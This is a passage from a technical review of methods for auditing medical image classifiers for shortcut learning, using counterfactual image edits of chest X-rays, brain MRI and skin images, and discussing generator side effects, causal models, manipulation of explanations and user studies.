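The absolute shift grew with the bias in the training data for all three cues. The most biased classifiers had an AUC of 0.98 on test images with the same bias, but only 0.58 to 0.70 on balanced images. This drop shows that the classifiers for which the edits gave large shifts had learned the shortcut.

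The classifiers trained on balanced data serve as a reference because they had no reason to learn the cue. For pacemakers, their absolute shift was already 0.12, so the 0.15 at the middle level of bias looks like almost no increase. The signed shift separates the two cases more clearly, because removing a pacemaker lowered the score by 0.14 on average at the middle level and hardly changed it in the balanced case. An auditor who reported only the absolute shift could have missed this difference.

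The numbers are not comparable across cues because some edits were stronger than others. FastDiME's edits moved a cue detector's score by an average of 0.76 for pacemakers, 0.37 for rulers and 0.22 for chest drains. If many drains were still partly visible after removal, the shift of −0.04 would understate how much the most biased classifier relied on them.

Weng and colleagues also warn that the generator may have learned the same spurious correlation as the classifier under test, and so might remove signs of disease along with a pacemaker. They trained the detector that guides the edits using only images of patients with the disease, so it could not rely on the disease to detect a pacemaker. This reduces the risk, but some of their edits still changed more than the intended cue.

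Despite that weakness, editing can separate cues that subgroup tests cannot. If pacemakers usually appear in X-rays that also carry a text marker, a drop in AUC on balanced images does not show which of the two the classifier relies on. Removing the pacemaker while leaving the text in place can show whether the classifier's output depends on the pacemaker itself.

### Structural causal models

Some suspected shortcuts have no single location. A scanner affects the whole image, and so does the position of the patient. Both also tend to go together with other facts about the patient, so researchers need to state which variables affect which before they can change one alone. A structural causal model does this by giving each variable an equation:

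*x*_k = *f*_k(pa_k, *u*_k)

Here pa_k is the set of the variable's direct causes, called its parents, and *u*_k is a noise term for everything else that influences it. In a diagram of the model, an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, and the arrows never form a loop.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out three steps for answering a "what if" question about an individual with such a model:

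1. **Abduction.** Use the observed data to work out the individual's noise terms.
2. **Action.** Set the chosen variable to its new value and cut the arrows leading into it.
3. **Prediction.** Recalculate whatever depends on that variable, keeping the individual's noise terms.

Suppose the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory, measures 3.0 millilitres on average at hospital A and 3.4 at hospital B, and the model is volume = hospital average + *u*. A patient at hospital A has a volume of 3.2, so abduction gives *u* = 0.2. The action step changes the hospital to B. Prediction then gives 3.4 + 0.2 = 3.6, the model's estimate of the volume the same person would have had if scanned at B.

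The variable's causes keep their original values because the second step cuts the arrows from them. Its effects do change, and *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020) describes an algorithm that updates each effect only after all its causes are up to date. The diagram therefore determines what else changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs. Patients with severe effusion often cannot stand, so radiographers are more likely to X-ray them lying down. When the model included an arrow from effusion to position, editing the effusion also changed the position in 307 of 1,500 images. To measure the effect of effusion alone, an auditor would have to hold the position fixed.

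The method assumes no unobserved confounders, meaning that nothing left out of the model influences both the edited variable and the image or measurement. In the hippocampus example, hospital B might treat younger patients, whose hippocampi are larger. If the model omits age, the 0.4-millilitre difference combines the effects of scanner and age, and "changing the hospital" also makes the patient's brain look younger.

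Xing and colleagues accept that real data probably violate this assumption, and nobody can test it from the images and labels alone. *Pioneering new paths*, a review of generative models in research on neurological disease, notes that the results also depend on the causal diagram being correct, and that observational data may not be enough to identify the right one. Researchers therefore have to rely partly on medical knowledge to choose the diagram's arrows.

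### Site and sex in a Parkinson's classifier

Studies of Parkinson's disease often combine brain scans from many hospitals, so a model can use the hospital where a scan was taken as a shortcut, as models did when detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays.

One way to look for reliance on a suspected shortcut, such as the site where a scan was taken, is to test whether the classifier's internal values contain information about it. *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson's disease classification* describes such a test. The researchers froze a trained Parkinson's classifier, replaced its last layer and trained the new layer to predict possible sources of bias, including sex. If the new layer succeeds, the network contains that information, but the original last layer may have ignored it.

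In *Evaluating Shortcut Utilization in Deep Learning Disease Classification through Counterfactual Analysis*, Vigneshwaran, Stanley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a Parkinson's disease classifier used information about site and sex. They had MRI scans of 835 people from nine sites, 426 with Parkinson's disease and 409 healthy. They left the scans unchanged and used a causal generative model to remove the influence of site from the activations in the classifier's second-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to calculate the diagnosis. The AUC fell from 0.74 to 0.65. Removing the influence of sex in the same way changed the AUC by only 0.004.

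*Improved multi-site Parkinson's disease classification using neuroimaging data with counterfactual inference* (Vigneshwaran, Wilms and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper from the same group, shows how this kind of removal can work. The team used 70 brain-volume measurements from 415 people at six sites. Their causal diagram had an arrow from site to every measurement and no arrows between measurements. They trained a normalising flow, a network that can turn noise into data and data back into noise. They ran it backwards, from data to noise, to perform abduction. They then set the site to a chosen base site and ran the flow forwards to get the values each person might have had there.

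The conversion raised the classifier's weighted F1 score from 0.36 to 0.68 at a site that was not in its training data. This score combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, and 1 is perfect. Without the conversion, the classifier labelled everyone at the site healthy. But the team noted that the sites could differ in their patients as well as their scanners. A diagram with only site and brain measurements cannot separate the two.

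That problem also makes the fall in AUC from 0.74 to 0.65 in the 2026 study harder to interpret. If some sites had patients with more advanced disease, removing site information could also remove real signs of Parkinson's, and the AUC would fall even if the classifier did not use the scanner as a shortcut. The result for sex is reassuring because it shows that removing an attribute does not always damage the classifier. But removing sex is not a full null edit, because site may be linked to many more of the classifier's activations than sex is.

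A change in AUC shows only whether a cue helped the classifier rank the patients tested, not how much the cue shifted their scores. In the skin-marking study, for example, ink caused many more false alarms but only a small fall in AUC. Vigneshwaran and colleagues conclude that the classifier did not use sex as a shortcut, but a classifier could give men higher scores than women and still have almost the same AUC after the correction. The average shift in men's and women's scores would show whether the classifier used sex.

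Working on activations avoids the need to generate a convincing three-dimensional brain scan, but it leaves no image for a radiologist to check. Other researchers have avoided the problem of missing counterfactuals by creating synthetic scans in which they control the shortcut. *Parkinson’s Classification and the Hidden Traps of Multi-Site Data*, an article from MIDAS, a data-science institute at the University of Michigan, describes one such framework, called SIMBA.

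### Flipping the view of a chest X-ray

In September 2026, Xing and colleagues released RadCF, a generator for editing chest X-rays. It can change the view, among other attributes. The beam passes from back to front in a posteroanterior (PA) view, usually with the patient standing, and from front to back in an anteroposterior (AP) view, often because the patient is too ill to stand. The view changes the apparent shape of the whole chest.

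RadCF treats the view, the patient's sex and age, and the presence of effusion as the parents of the image. An encoder *E* compresses the X-ray, and a flow *T* converts noise into a compressed image with the stated attributes. As in the brain study, running the flow backwards performs abduction:

*u* = *T*⁻¹(*E*(*x*), actual view, sex, age, effusion)

To make the edit, the software changes the view, keeps *u* and the other attributes, and runs the flow forwards. A decoder *D* turns the result into an image:

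*x′* = *D*(*T*(*u*, opposite view, sex, age, effusion))

Xing and colleagues first trained the generator on 223,414 X-rays from Stanford, then adapted it with 100,000 from the NIH. To test it as an auditing tool, they simulated ten levels of spurious correlation between view and effusion, and at each level trained classifiers to detect effusion. In the least biased training set, 17.9% of PA images and 9.9% of AP images showed effusion. In the most biased, 81.0% of PA images and 0.6% of AP images did.

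The team then flipped the view of every test image. The share of decisions that changed rose from 11% at the lowest level of bias to 47% at the highest, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between bias and change rate. The AUC on real images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84. As a control, the team made ordinary alterations, such as mirroring, slight shifts and colour changes. The change rate for these stayed flat across the ten levels, so the biased classifiers were not just more sensitive to any disturbance.

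The AUC was somewhat informative, since it declined as the bias grew. In the most biased training set, ranking patients by view alone would have given an AUC of about 0.96. The much lower AUC on real test images suggests that those images did not share the full bias, so testing had already detected some of the damage. But a developer with a single classifier and an AUC of 0.72 would know only that the classifier was mediocre, while the view flips point to a reason.

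The trend is more certain than the exact percentages. In a separate experiment on ways of retraining, untreated classifiers changed 7% of their decisions at the lowest level of bias and 59% at the highest. The 59% had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across five training runs. Even at the lowest level of bias, effusion was nearly twice as common in PA images as in AP images, so the 11% may partly reflect reliance on view.

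### Whether the view flip changed only the view

Xing and colleagues checked the edited images with a separate classifier for each attribute. The view flip succeeded in 99.6% of images. The classifiers still identified the patient's original sex in 95%, but the original effusion status in only about 73%. If flipping the view sometimes added or removed signs of fluid, a good effusion classifier should change its prediction for those images, and the audit would wrongly count that change as reliance on the view.

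Some of the missing 27% comes from the checking classifier's own errors. To stop it from using the view as a shortcut, the team trained separate effusion checkers for PA and AP images, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.81 on real X-rays. Checkers with those AUCs also misclassify many unedited images. But they classified effusion correctly in 81% of images after a change of sex and 83% after a change of age, so the view flip seems to disturb the signs of effusion more than the other edits do. Three other types of generator had similar results after a view flip, from 71% to 76%, so the problem is not specific to RadCF.

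The AUC of the least biased classifiers fell from 0.84 to 0.75 on view-flipped images, which supports the same conclusion. If those classifiers relied mainly on signs of effusion and the edit had preserved those signs, their AUC should have stayed about the same. Their slight reliance on view may explain part of the fall, but damage to the signs of effusion probably contributed too.

Lost effusion signs could account for much of the 11% at the lowest level of bias, but they do not easily explain the rise to 47%, because the generator was the same at every level. A classifier that relies on the view should also, if anything, respond less to a change in the fluid than one that has learned what effusion looks like. The increase is therefore good evidence that view flips detect reliance on the view, even though each classifier's rate includes changes with other causes.

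This matters in practice because an auditor usually has one classifier, not ten with known levels of bias. If flipping the view changed 20% of its decisions, the auditor would need to know how many would have changed anyway. The ordinary alterations in Xing and colleagues' control can't show this because they were made without the generator. A closer null edit would be to have RadCF rebuild each X-ray with its original view. The team found that such rebuilding changes an image's appearance very little, but similar-looking images can still receive different scores, as happened with the autoencoder behind latent shift.

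*CPathOGen* (2026), a generator for images of stained tissue, includes this comparison. It produces the baseline and edited images from the same noise, changing only the attribute under test, and then measures the result to verify the intended change. Any effect the generator has on every image is present in both versions, so it largely cancels out. This would not solve the problem with effusion, because signs of fluid that are lost only when the view changes would still be missing from only the edited image.

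It also would not deal with unobserved confounders. If AP images more often show breathing tubes because the patients are sicker, and the model has no variable for severity, the generator could learn to add tubes when it changes a PA view to AP. A classifier that relied on tubes would then appear to rely on the view. Xing and colleagues looked for a related weakness by testing whether the four attributes could be predicted from the noise *u*, which should contain only what those attributes leave unexplained. In one version of RadCF, a simple linear formula could predict the original view from the noise with an AUC of 0.97. The noise, which RadCF holds fixed, therefore still contains information about the view that RadCF is supposed to change.

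## When an edit changes more than the auditor intended

Flipping the view of a chest X-ray measures a classifier's reliance on the view only if the flip changes nothing else. RadCF's view flip probably also disturbed signs of fluid around the lungs. Such side effects can make a sound classifier appear to rely on a shortcut. The opposite error can occur when a generator leaves a cue unchanged, which hides a real shortcut.

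### A false alarm from a faultless classifier

Suppose an auditor tests whether a classifier for enlarged hearts relies on lung masses by having a generator add a mass to each of 100 normal X-rays. The mass appears every time, but in 40 of the images the heart also becomes larger. The classifier responds only to heart size, giving normal hearts a score of 0.1 and enlarged hearts a score of 0.8. The mean score still rises by 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.28, which the auditor could mistake for reliance on masses.

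The table compares this classifier with one that ignores the heart and raises its score by 0.28 for any mass.

| Classifier | Rise in the 40 images with a larger heart | Rise in the other 60 | Mean rise | Median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0.70 | 0 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Relies on the mass | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The mean cannot separate the effect of the intended edit from the effect of the change in heart size. Splitting the images by heart size separates them, but someone has to examine every edited image. The median also works here, though it would fail if the heart grew in more than half of the images, or grew slightly in all of them.

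### Where side effects come from

Many side effects come from entanglement, in which a generator changes two attributes together because they occur together in its training data. If most patients with a lung mass in that data also have a large heart, a generator can learn to enlarge the heart when it adds a mass. The generators in the skin audit had a similar problem with skin tone and lighting. Monteiro, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, suggest resampling the training data so that the attributes are no longer correlated. This works only if the data contain every combination of attributes, including masses with normal hearts.

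Side effects can also involve attributes that a radiologist would not think to check. Min, You and colleagues (2026) give an example in *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation*. Several generators added edema, or fluid in the lung tissue, to an X-ray, and their edits also changed the age or race that other networks predicted for the patient. On real X-rays, a network predicted patients' self-reported race with an AUC of 0.996. On images edited by the generators RadEdit and BiomedJourney, the AUC fell to 0.80 and 0.79, respectively. The correlation between predicted and actual age fell from 0.89 to 0.48 for RadEdit and 0.64 for BiomedJourney. If a diagnostic classifier gives older patients higher scores, an edit that also makes the patient look older could raise the score for that reason alone.

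Min and colleagues' own generator, InstructX2X, did much better, with an AUC of 0.98 for race and a correlation of 0.83 for age. It restricts each edit to the region where the disease usually appears, but this explains little of the improvement. Without the restriction, the figures were still 0.96 and 0.82, and RadEdit did worse with the same disease masks. The training data probably mattered more, because InstructX2X learned from aligned pairs of X-rays of the same patient at different times. The patient's race was therefore the same in both images, and their age was nearly the same.

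### RoentMod and four chest X-ray models

*RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes an audit of real models in which enlarged hearts appeared in edited chest X-rays, though the prompts hadn't requested them. The generator, also called RoentMod, adds a disease to a chest X-ray from a text prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". It combines RoentGen, a diffusion model that generates chest X-rays from text, with a general image-editing program. RoentMod adds noise to the whole X-ray before denoising it, so the edit can also change areas outside the left upper lobe.

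The team applied eight prompts to 100 normal X-rays. A radiologist and a radiology resident each read 400 of the 800 edited images without knowing the prompts. They judged 93% of the images realistic. For six of the prompts, the requested disease appeared in 89–99% of images. The other two, emphysema and lung nodules, appeared less reliably, so the team dropped them. The team acknowledges that the results may have looked better than they were because the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison.

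The team then tested four publicly available models. Two came from the TorchXRayVision software library, one trained on four X-ray collections and the other only on the NIH collection. The other two were foundation models, Ark+ and Google's ElixrB. RoentMod added one of the six remaining diseases to normal X-rays, and the team compared each model's scores before and after. To make the models comparable, they converted each score to its percentile among that model's scores on the whole collection, then took the median change.

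All four models gave higher scores for diseases RoentMod had not been asked to add. ElixrB had some of the largest rises, 58 to 75 percentile points for pneumonia and edema. Ark+ had the smallest rises overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for the other diseases by 20 to 58 points. Cooke and colleagues concluded that all the models probably use one disease as a shortcut to another. Percentiles do not show how many diagnoses would change, because when most scores lie close together, a tiny rise in score can move an image up many percentile points.

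However, the readers also found an enlarged heart, or cardiomegaly, in 35–50% of the images for most other prompts, and in 92% of those for edema, though these prompts hadn't asked for one. They found edema in 46% of the images for cardiomegaly. RoentGen was trained on X-rays from a Boston hospital, 21% of which were labeled for cardiomegaly. Heart failure often causes edema, so it is medically plausible for the two to appear together. But for an auditor who wants to measure the effect of edema alone, the larger heart is still a side effect.

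Much of the rise in cardiomegaly scores could therefore come from the classifier correctly detecting larger hearts. The team's use of medians partly guards against this, since a faultless classifier's median would not move if fewer than half of the hearts had changed. But hearts that grew too little for a reader to call them enlarged could still raise the median percentile.

Cooke and colleagues also compared the models' median scores with how often the readers had seen each disease in the edited images. This is a sensible reference, because a model should not be penalized for detecting a heart that really is enlarged, but a median score and a frequency measure different things. In the worked example, readers would find an enlarged heart in 40% of the images, while the faultless classifier's median score would stay at 0.1. A cleaner test would measure the rise in cardiomegaly scores only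 in images where the reader saw a normal heart.

It is harder to attribute the rises for other diseases to unintended changes in the images. Adding edema changed the models' scores for hernia, for example, but the readers seldom saw unrequested diseases that were medically unrelated to the requested one. Ark+ was the best of the four models at detecting cardiomegaly and edema in real X-rays from the Boston hospital, with AUCs of 0.86 and 0.83, yet it showed the smallest rises. This is indirect evidence that the models were not just correctly detecting enlarged hearts and edema that nobody had requested.

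The models probably respond to more than the disease they are scoring, but the experiment cannot identify what else affects their scores. A higher hernia score after an edema edit could come from the edema, from the enlarged heart that usually accompanied it, or from a faint trace that RoentMod leaves on every image. The team compared edited images with untouched originals, so any such trace counts towards the rise. They could have made a null edit for comparison by running the same X-rays through RoentMod with a prompt for a normal scan. A model that the team retrained on RoentMod images showed few of these rises, but it may have learned to ignore the generator's traces.

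### Keeping the edit in one place

Cooke and colleagues suggest region-specific editing as a remedy. A mask over the left upper lobe would keep a generator from enlarging the heart when it adds a mass there. Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, describe a generator that learns such a mask for each request. With *A* as the mask, *y* as the generator's proposed image and *x* as the original, the final image is

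*x′* = (1 − *A*) · *x* + *A* · *y*

Wherever the learned mask *A* is zero, the original pixels remain. This reduced the average change in regions that should stay the same from 0.0190 to 0.0075, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Some change remained because the mask can include the wrong pixels.

Afaq and Raza count an edit as valid only if the image is usable, shows the requested change and no unintended one, and passes a quality check. Of 2,400 edits, 97.4% made the requested change but only 93.5% were valid. About 94 images therefore showed the requested change but failed for another reason. Two readers who did not know which method had produced each image assessed 240 of the requests and judged 93.3% of the edits valid.

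That is far better than a generator that enlarges the heart in a third or more of its images, but a mask can't prevent unintended changes inside the region it leaves open. If the generator always draws a hazy patch of lung around a mass, the mask will allow both.

### A shortcut that the generator hides

Researchers sometimes deliberately keep a generator away from a known artefact. Fathi, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *DeCoDEx*, wanted counterfactual images that showed signs of disease even when the classifier relied on something else. Their method, also called DeCoDEx, guides a diffusion model much as DiME does, but adds a detector, a network that recognises the artefact. The software minimises

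*L* = λ_c · *L*_class + λ_d · *L*_det + λ_p · *L*_perc

As in DiME, *L*_class is low when the classifier's decision changes, and *L*_perc is low when the edited image stays close to the original. *L*_det is low when the detector finds the artefact present or absent in the edited image, matching the original. If the classifier's gradient moves the image towards losing the artefact, the detector's gradient opposes that change.

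The team tested DeCoDEx on chest X-rays with and without pleural effusion. In one dataset, they drew a black dot in the centre of most images with effusion and a minority of healthy ones. In the other, the shortcut was medical devices such as tubes and pacemakers. In both, the majority groups outnumbered the minority groups by nine to one. The table compares DeCoDEx with the same generator run without the detector. Its last column is the Spurious Correlation Latching Score, the average absolute change in the detector's score between the original image and the counterfactual.

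| Artefact | Generator | Decisions flipped | Detector's finding unchanged | Latching score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | Without detector | 90% | 26% | 0.74 |
| Dot | DeCoDEx | 100% | 98% | 0.06 |
| Medical devices | Without detector | 97% | 76% | 0.20 |
| Medical devices | DeCoDEx | 89% | 99% | 0.07 |

Without the detector, the generator often flipped the classifier's decision by adding or removing the dot. DeCoDEx left the dot alone and changed the lower corners of the lungs, where effusion collects. Its images show the disease better but explain the classifier less faithfully. On real images, the dot-trained classifier recognised 97% of effusions with a dot and 2.2% of those without one, so it relied almost entirely on the dot. Someone who saw only the DeCoDEx images would conclude that the classifier examined the lungs.

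The 2.2% also makes it unclear what flipped the classifier's decision. The classifier reported effusion every time DeCoDEx drew one on a healthy X-ray without a dot, but almost never when real patients had an effusion and no dot. The generator must therefore have added something besides the visible effusion that the classifier responds to. Fathi and colleagues acknowledge that their images contain minor changes throughout. The classifier trained with medical devices recognised 75% of effusions without a device, so its DeCoDEx images are less misleading.

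If a counterfactual search isn't allowed to change a cue, it will hide the model's reliance on that cue. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) makes this point about DiCE, a program for tabular data that lets users choose which features a counterfactual may change. If they leave out sensitive features such as demographic attributes, the explanations will never reveal discrimination.

An auditor can still use DeCoDEx alongside the unrestricted search. If the dot disappears from the unrestricted image but stays in the DeCoDEx image, the comparison exposes the shortcut.

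### Changes that nobody can see

The faint changes in the DeCoDEx images are a problem for any audit in which people compare pictures. They can point out a larger heart or a missing dot, but not a slight shift in thousands of pixels, so they may attribute the classifier's flipped prediction to the visible change that came with it. Cooke and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own tests. A realism study cannot detect the problem, because an image can look real and still contain a pattern that changes a classifier's score.

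Generators can also introduce unintended changes when auditors use them on another hospital's images. When Xing and colleagues adapted RadCF to the NIH X-rays without retraining the part that compresses and rebuilds images, even an edit meant to change nothing altered the area around the lungs. The difference from the original was 0.092 on a perceptual scale where zero means identical. Retraining that part reduced the difference to 0.015.

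### Explanations that someone has arranged

The errors so far have been accidental, but a developer who wants to pass an audit can also create them on purpose. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* shows this with models trained on tables of loan and crime data. The researchers trained each model together with a small, fixed change to its input. On unaltered records, counterfactual searches found that men and women needed changes of about the same size to get a favourable decision. When the researchers added the small change to men's records, the searches found much easier ways for men to get one. In one example, adding half a year to a man's age was enough.

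The manipulation works because these searches move step by step towards a better score and stop at the first solution they reach. The model is trained so that searches from the original records stop at a distant solution, while searches from altered records stop at a nearby one. Across the datasets and four search methods, the changes found for the favoured group became 2 to 20 times smaller, with no loss of accuracy. Manipulation was harder when the search started from a slightly randomised point, when it could change fewer features, and when the model was simpler.

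More recent work shows that a dishonest developer may not need to tamper with the model. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study developers who generate several correct explanations and disclose a convenient one. In their example, the explanation with the fewest changes alters a loan applicant's income and gender. A lender that doesn't want to mention gender can measure distance differently, so that the "closest" explanation instead adds €1,000 of income, a permanent job and one year of age.

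Hinns and colleagues found that cherry-picked explanations were hard to detect, even when the auditor had full access to the procedure. Cherry-picking often affected the explanations' measured quality less than ordinary variation between them did. They recommend reproducible, standardised procedures instead of trying to detect cherry-picking afterwards.

These experiments used tabular data, not medical images, so they do not show how easily a developer could mislead an image audit. But many image methods also use gradients, and they involve more choices, including the generator, the loss weights and the random noise. An auditor can make it harder to pick favorable outputs by fixing these choices, and the rule for discarding images, before seeing any results.

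### Checks and what each can rule out

Monteiro and colleagues propose three ways to test a generator without knowing the correct edited image. Here, *g*(*x*, *a*, *a′*) is the result of changing image *x* from attributes *a* to attributes *a′*.

- **Composition** requires that a null edit returns the original, *g*(*x*, *a*, *a*) = *x*. Repeating the null edit several times makes small corruptions easier to see.
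- **Reversibility** requires that an edit followed by its opposite returns the original, *g*(*g*(*x*, *a*, *a′*), *a′*, *a*) = *x*.
- **Effectiveness** requires that the edited image has the attributes *a′*, usually according to a separate classifier for each attribute.

Each of these tests, like the other checks available to an auditor, excludes some explanations for a change in score and leaves others open.

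| Check | What it can rule out | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Null edit, scored by the audited classifier | That processing by the generator alone explains the change in score | Side effects that appear only with the real edit |
| Composition | Visible damage from rebuilding the image | Faint changes that move the score |
| Reversibility | Permanent loss of the patient's own anatomy | Side effects that reverse with the edit, such as a heart that grows and shrinks with the mass |
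| Effectiveness | Failed edits, and changes to other attributes that have a checker | Attributes that nobody recorded |
| Opposed pairs, edited towards each diagnosis | Changes common to both versions, such as blur | Entangled attributes that move in opposite directions |
| Retrained generator | An accident of one training run | Entanglement learned from the same data |
| Unbiased control classifier | That the generator alone explains why the artefact changes | Other differences between the two classifiers |
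| Direct pixel edit | Entanglement in a generator | Cues that no simple formula can change |

*Counterfactual Generative Modeling with Variational Causal Inference* (2024) points out that a generator that always returns the original image would score perfectly on composition and reversibility. One generator that Xing and colleagues tested came close to doing this when changing patients' ages. Its reversibility error was zero to three decimal places, but its images missed the requested age by an average of 22.5 years, compared with 9.4 for RadCF.

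Composition is also unsuitable for some diffusion models, according to *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025). These models use classifier-free guidance, which amplifies the difference between the network's predictions with and without the requested attributes. Afaq and Raza's generator, for example, multiplies that difference by three. As a result, requesting the attributes an image already has can still change the image.

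Effectiveness depends on the classifier used to check the edits, and Monteiro and colleagues warn that this classifier may use shortcuts too. If it has learned to associate masses with large hearts, it may classify an edit as successful when only the heart has changed. RadCF changed the effusion status successfully in 66% of images according to Xing and colleagues' own classifiers, but in 32% to 47% according to six independent classifiers, which they tried on one set of edited images. A competing generator, which the team had trained further to score well on checking classifiers, scored 99% on their own classifiers and 63–77% on the independent ones. The six classifiers ranked the generators in nearly the same order, so effectiveness is better for choosing a generator than for estimating how often its edits work.

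The control classifier helps test whether an artefact changes because the classifier relies on it or because of the generator. In *Debiasing Counterfactuals In the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Kumar, Fathi and colleagues (2023) trained two classifiers on the same X-rays, in which most of the sick patients' images had a black dot. One used ordinary training, and the other used Group-DRO, a method that considers each combination of disease and artefact separately, so a classifier cannot do well by performing well only on the largest groups. The team then trained a generator against each classifier.

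The two sets of counterfactuals scored almost the same on the usual quality measures. Similarity to the originals was 98.0% for the ordinary classifier and 98.4% for the control. The latching score, which Kumar and colleagues introduced in this paper, was 0.80 for the ordinary classifier and 0.12 for the control. With medical devices instead of dots, the scores were 0.76 and 0.22.

Both generators had discriminators that compared their output with real sick or healthy images, a setup similar to the one behind the misleading red dot in the skin experiment. Here the control's generator left the dot nearly unchanged despite having the same kind of discriminator, so the ordinary classifier must have contributed to the difference. To train such a control, however, an auditor needs images already labelled for the artefact, including some of sick patients without it and some of healthy patients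 with it.

Direct pixel edits do not use the generator, but they still need a null edit because even a simple edit can affect more than the cue under test. The brightness changes in the skin audit and the pasted colour charts both showed this.

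## Whether experts can find a shortcut that nobody suspected

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew which cue to check because they had planted it or knew about it from earlier work. An auditor with an unfamiliar classifier may not know which cues to check. The auditor has to confirm whether the classifier relies on cues someone has already named, such as a chest drain, and also notice visible cues that nobody has thought of. People can't see some cues, such as the faint traces a scanner leaves throughout an image.

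Counterfactual images work well for confirming a cue that someone already suspects. Some evidence suggests they also help experts notice cues nobody suspected, but there is little evidence on how many such cues experts miss. Looking at the images doesn't help when a cue is invisible to people, though software can still edit a suspected attribute and measure the effect on the model's output.

### Confirming a named cue

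An auditor who already suspects a particular cue can confirm it with targeted edits alone. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) tested whether people could also recognise a classifier's cues from counterfactuals. They showed 240 members of the public computer-generated pictures of two types of abstract animal, which differ in the position of their legs. In the classifier's training data, the type of animal also correlated with its colour and the shape of the blocks it was made of, but not with the background colour.

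One group of participants saw counterfactuals, another saw 50 ordinary images sorted by the classifier's score, and a third saw concept-based explanations. All participants then marked five named attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the classifier. The counterfactual group got 84.5% of the answers right and the sorted-image group got 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

The two groups made different mistakes. Of the participants who saw counterfactuals, 82% correctly marked the animal's colour as relevant, compared with 59% of those who saw sorted images. But only 79% correctly marked the background as irrelevant, compared with 96%. The counterfactuals had changed the background slightly, about a tenth as much as they changed the animal's colour. Twenty-one participants noticed the change, and 12 of them concluded that the background mattered.

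Sixt and colleagues generated the counterfactuals by running the classifier's own calculation backwards, so a separate generator can't have caused the side effect. Changing the background alone flipped 2.6% of the classifier's decisions, though in no consistent direction. A counterfactual can therefore draw attention to a cue that has a real but trivial effect.

The questionnaire also made the task easier than a real audit because it listed the attributes. Participants had to judge whether colour mattered, but they did not have to think of it themselves.

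### Explanations for people who do not know the cue

The strongest evidence that explanations fail to reveal unknown shortcuts is in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022). The paper describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the X-rays.

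To recreate this situation, they trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In each case they added a cue to the training images of one class. The cue was a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes or a blurred background. They then measured how much each model relied on the cue. If *j* is the class that went with the cue in training, the score is

P(model predicts *j* after the cue is added | model did not predict *j* before)

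They called a model reliant if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for all three cues.

The team compared four kinds of saliency map from the reliant and normal models, using a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. They regarded scores of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and scores above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range of similarity scores across the four kinds of map for models that estimate bone age from hand X-rays.

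| Measure | Maps compared | Desired similarity | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Reliant model's map of an image with the cue, and a map marking only the cue | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Reliant and normal models' maps of an image without the cue | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Reliant and normal models' maps of an image with the cue | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

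Heatmaps from models that relied on a shortcut highlighted a tag fairly well when the image contained one, but hardly picked out a blurred background. Heatmaps from normal models, which ignored the tag, also highlighted it to some extent, so an auditor could easily raise a false alarm.

An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may examine only images without one. On such images, three of the four kinds of map differed considerably between the reliant and normal models, with similarities of 0.35 to 0.39. But the engineer has only the reliant model, so she can't make this comparison.

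Adebayo and colleagues also tested concept scores, which measure how strongly a model's output responds to a concept that the auditor defines with example images. These scores revealed reliance on the tag and the stripes if the auditor tested for them, and they raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. They did not reveal reliance on blur. If the auditor tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or the finger joints, the scores gave no clear sign of a problem.

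The third method ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the auditor chose a tagged image, the ranking for the model that relied on the tag had more tagged images near the top. The auditor would still have to choose a tagged image and notice what the top-ranked images had in common.

The team then asked 200 people to judge a model that identifies dog breeds. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Only some participants learned in advance about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

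Among participants who had no warning, the median rating for the model that relied on a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The explanations made people hesitate, but not reject the model. With training-image rankings, the normal model also received a median of 3, so the rankings did not help people tell the two models apart. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown concept scores rejected the model that relied on a shortcut, giving it a median rating of 2.

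### How far the result applies to counterfactuals

Adebayo and colleagues did not test counterfactual images. Some of the failures they found should affect counterfactuals less, because a heatmap can only highlight what is already in the image, while a counterfactual search can add something new.

Adding the tag to X-rays that lack it would move more than 85% of them into the class that the reliant model associates with the tag. A search for a small change that produces that class is therefore likely to add a tag, as long as the generator has learned to draw one. The unrestricted generator in Fathi and colleagues' experiment often added or removed the black dot in this way.

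Counterfactuals may also be better at revealing blur, because a viewer who might miss a soft background in a single picture can see it beside a sharper version. The dermatologists in the skin audit did report differences in blurriness.

The problem of false alarms carries over, as the red dot in the skin experiment and the background in the abstract animals showed. A person must also still recognise that a visible change matters. The user study by Adebayo and colleagues is weaker evidence about medical experts, because its participants judged dogs and many had little technical experience.

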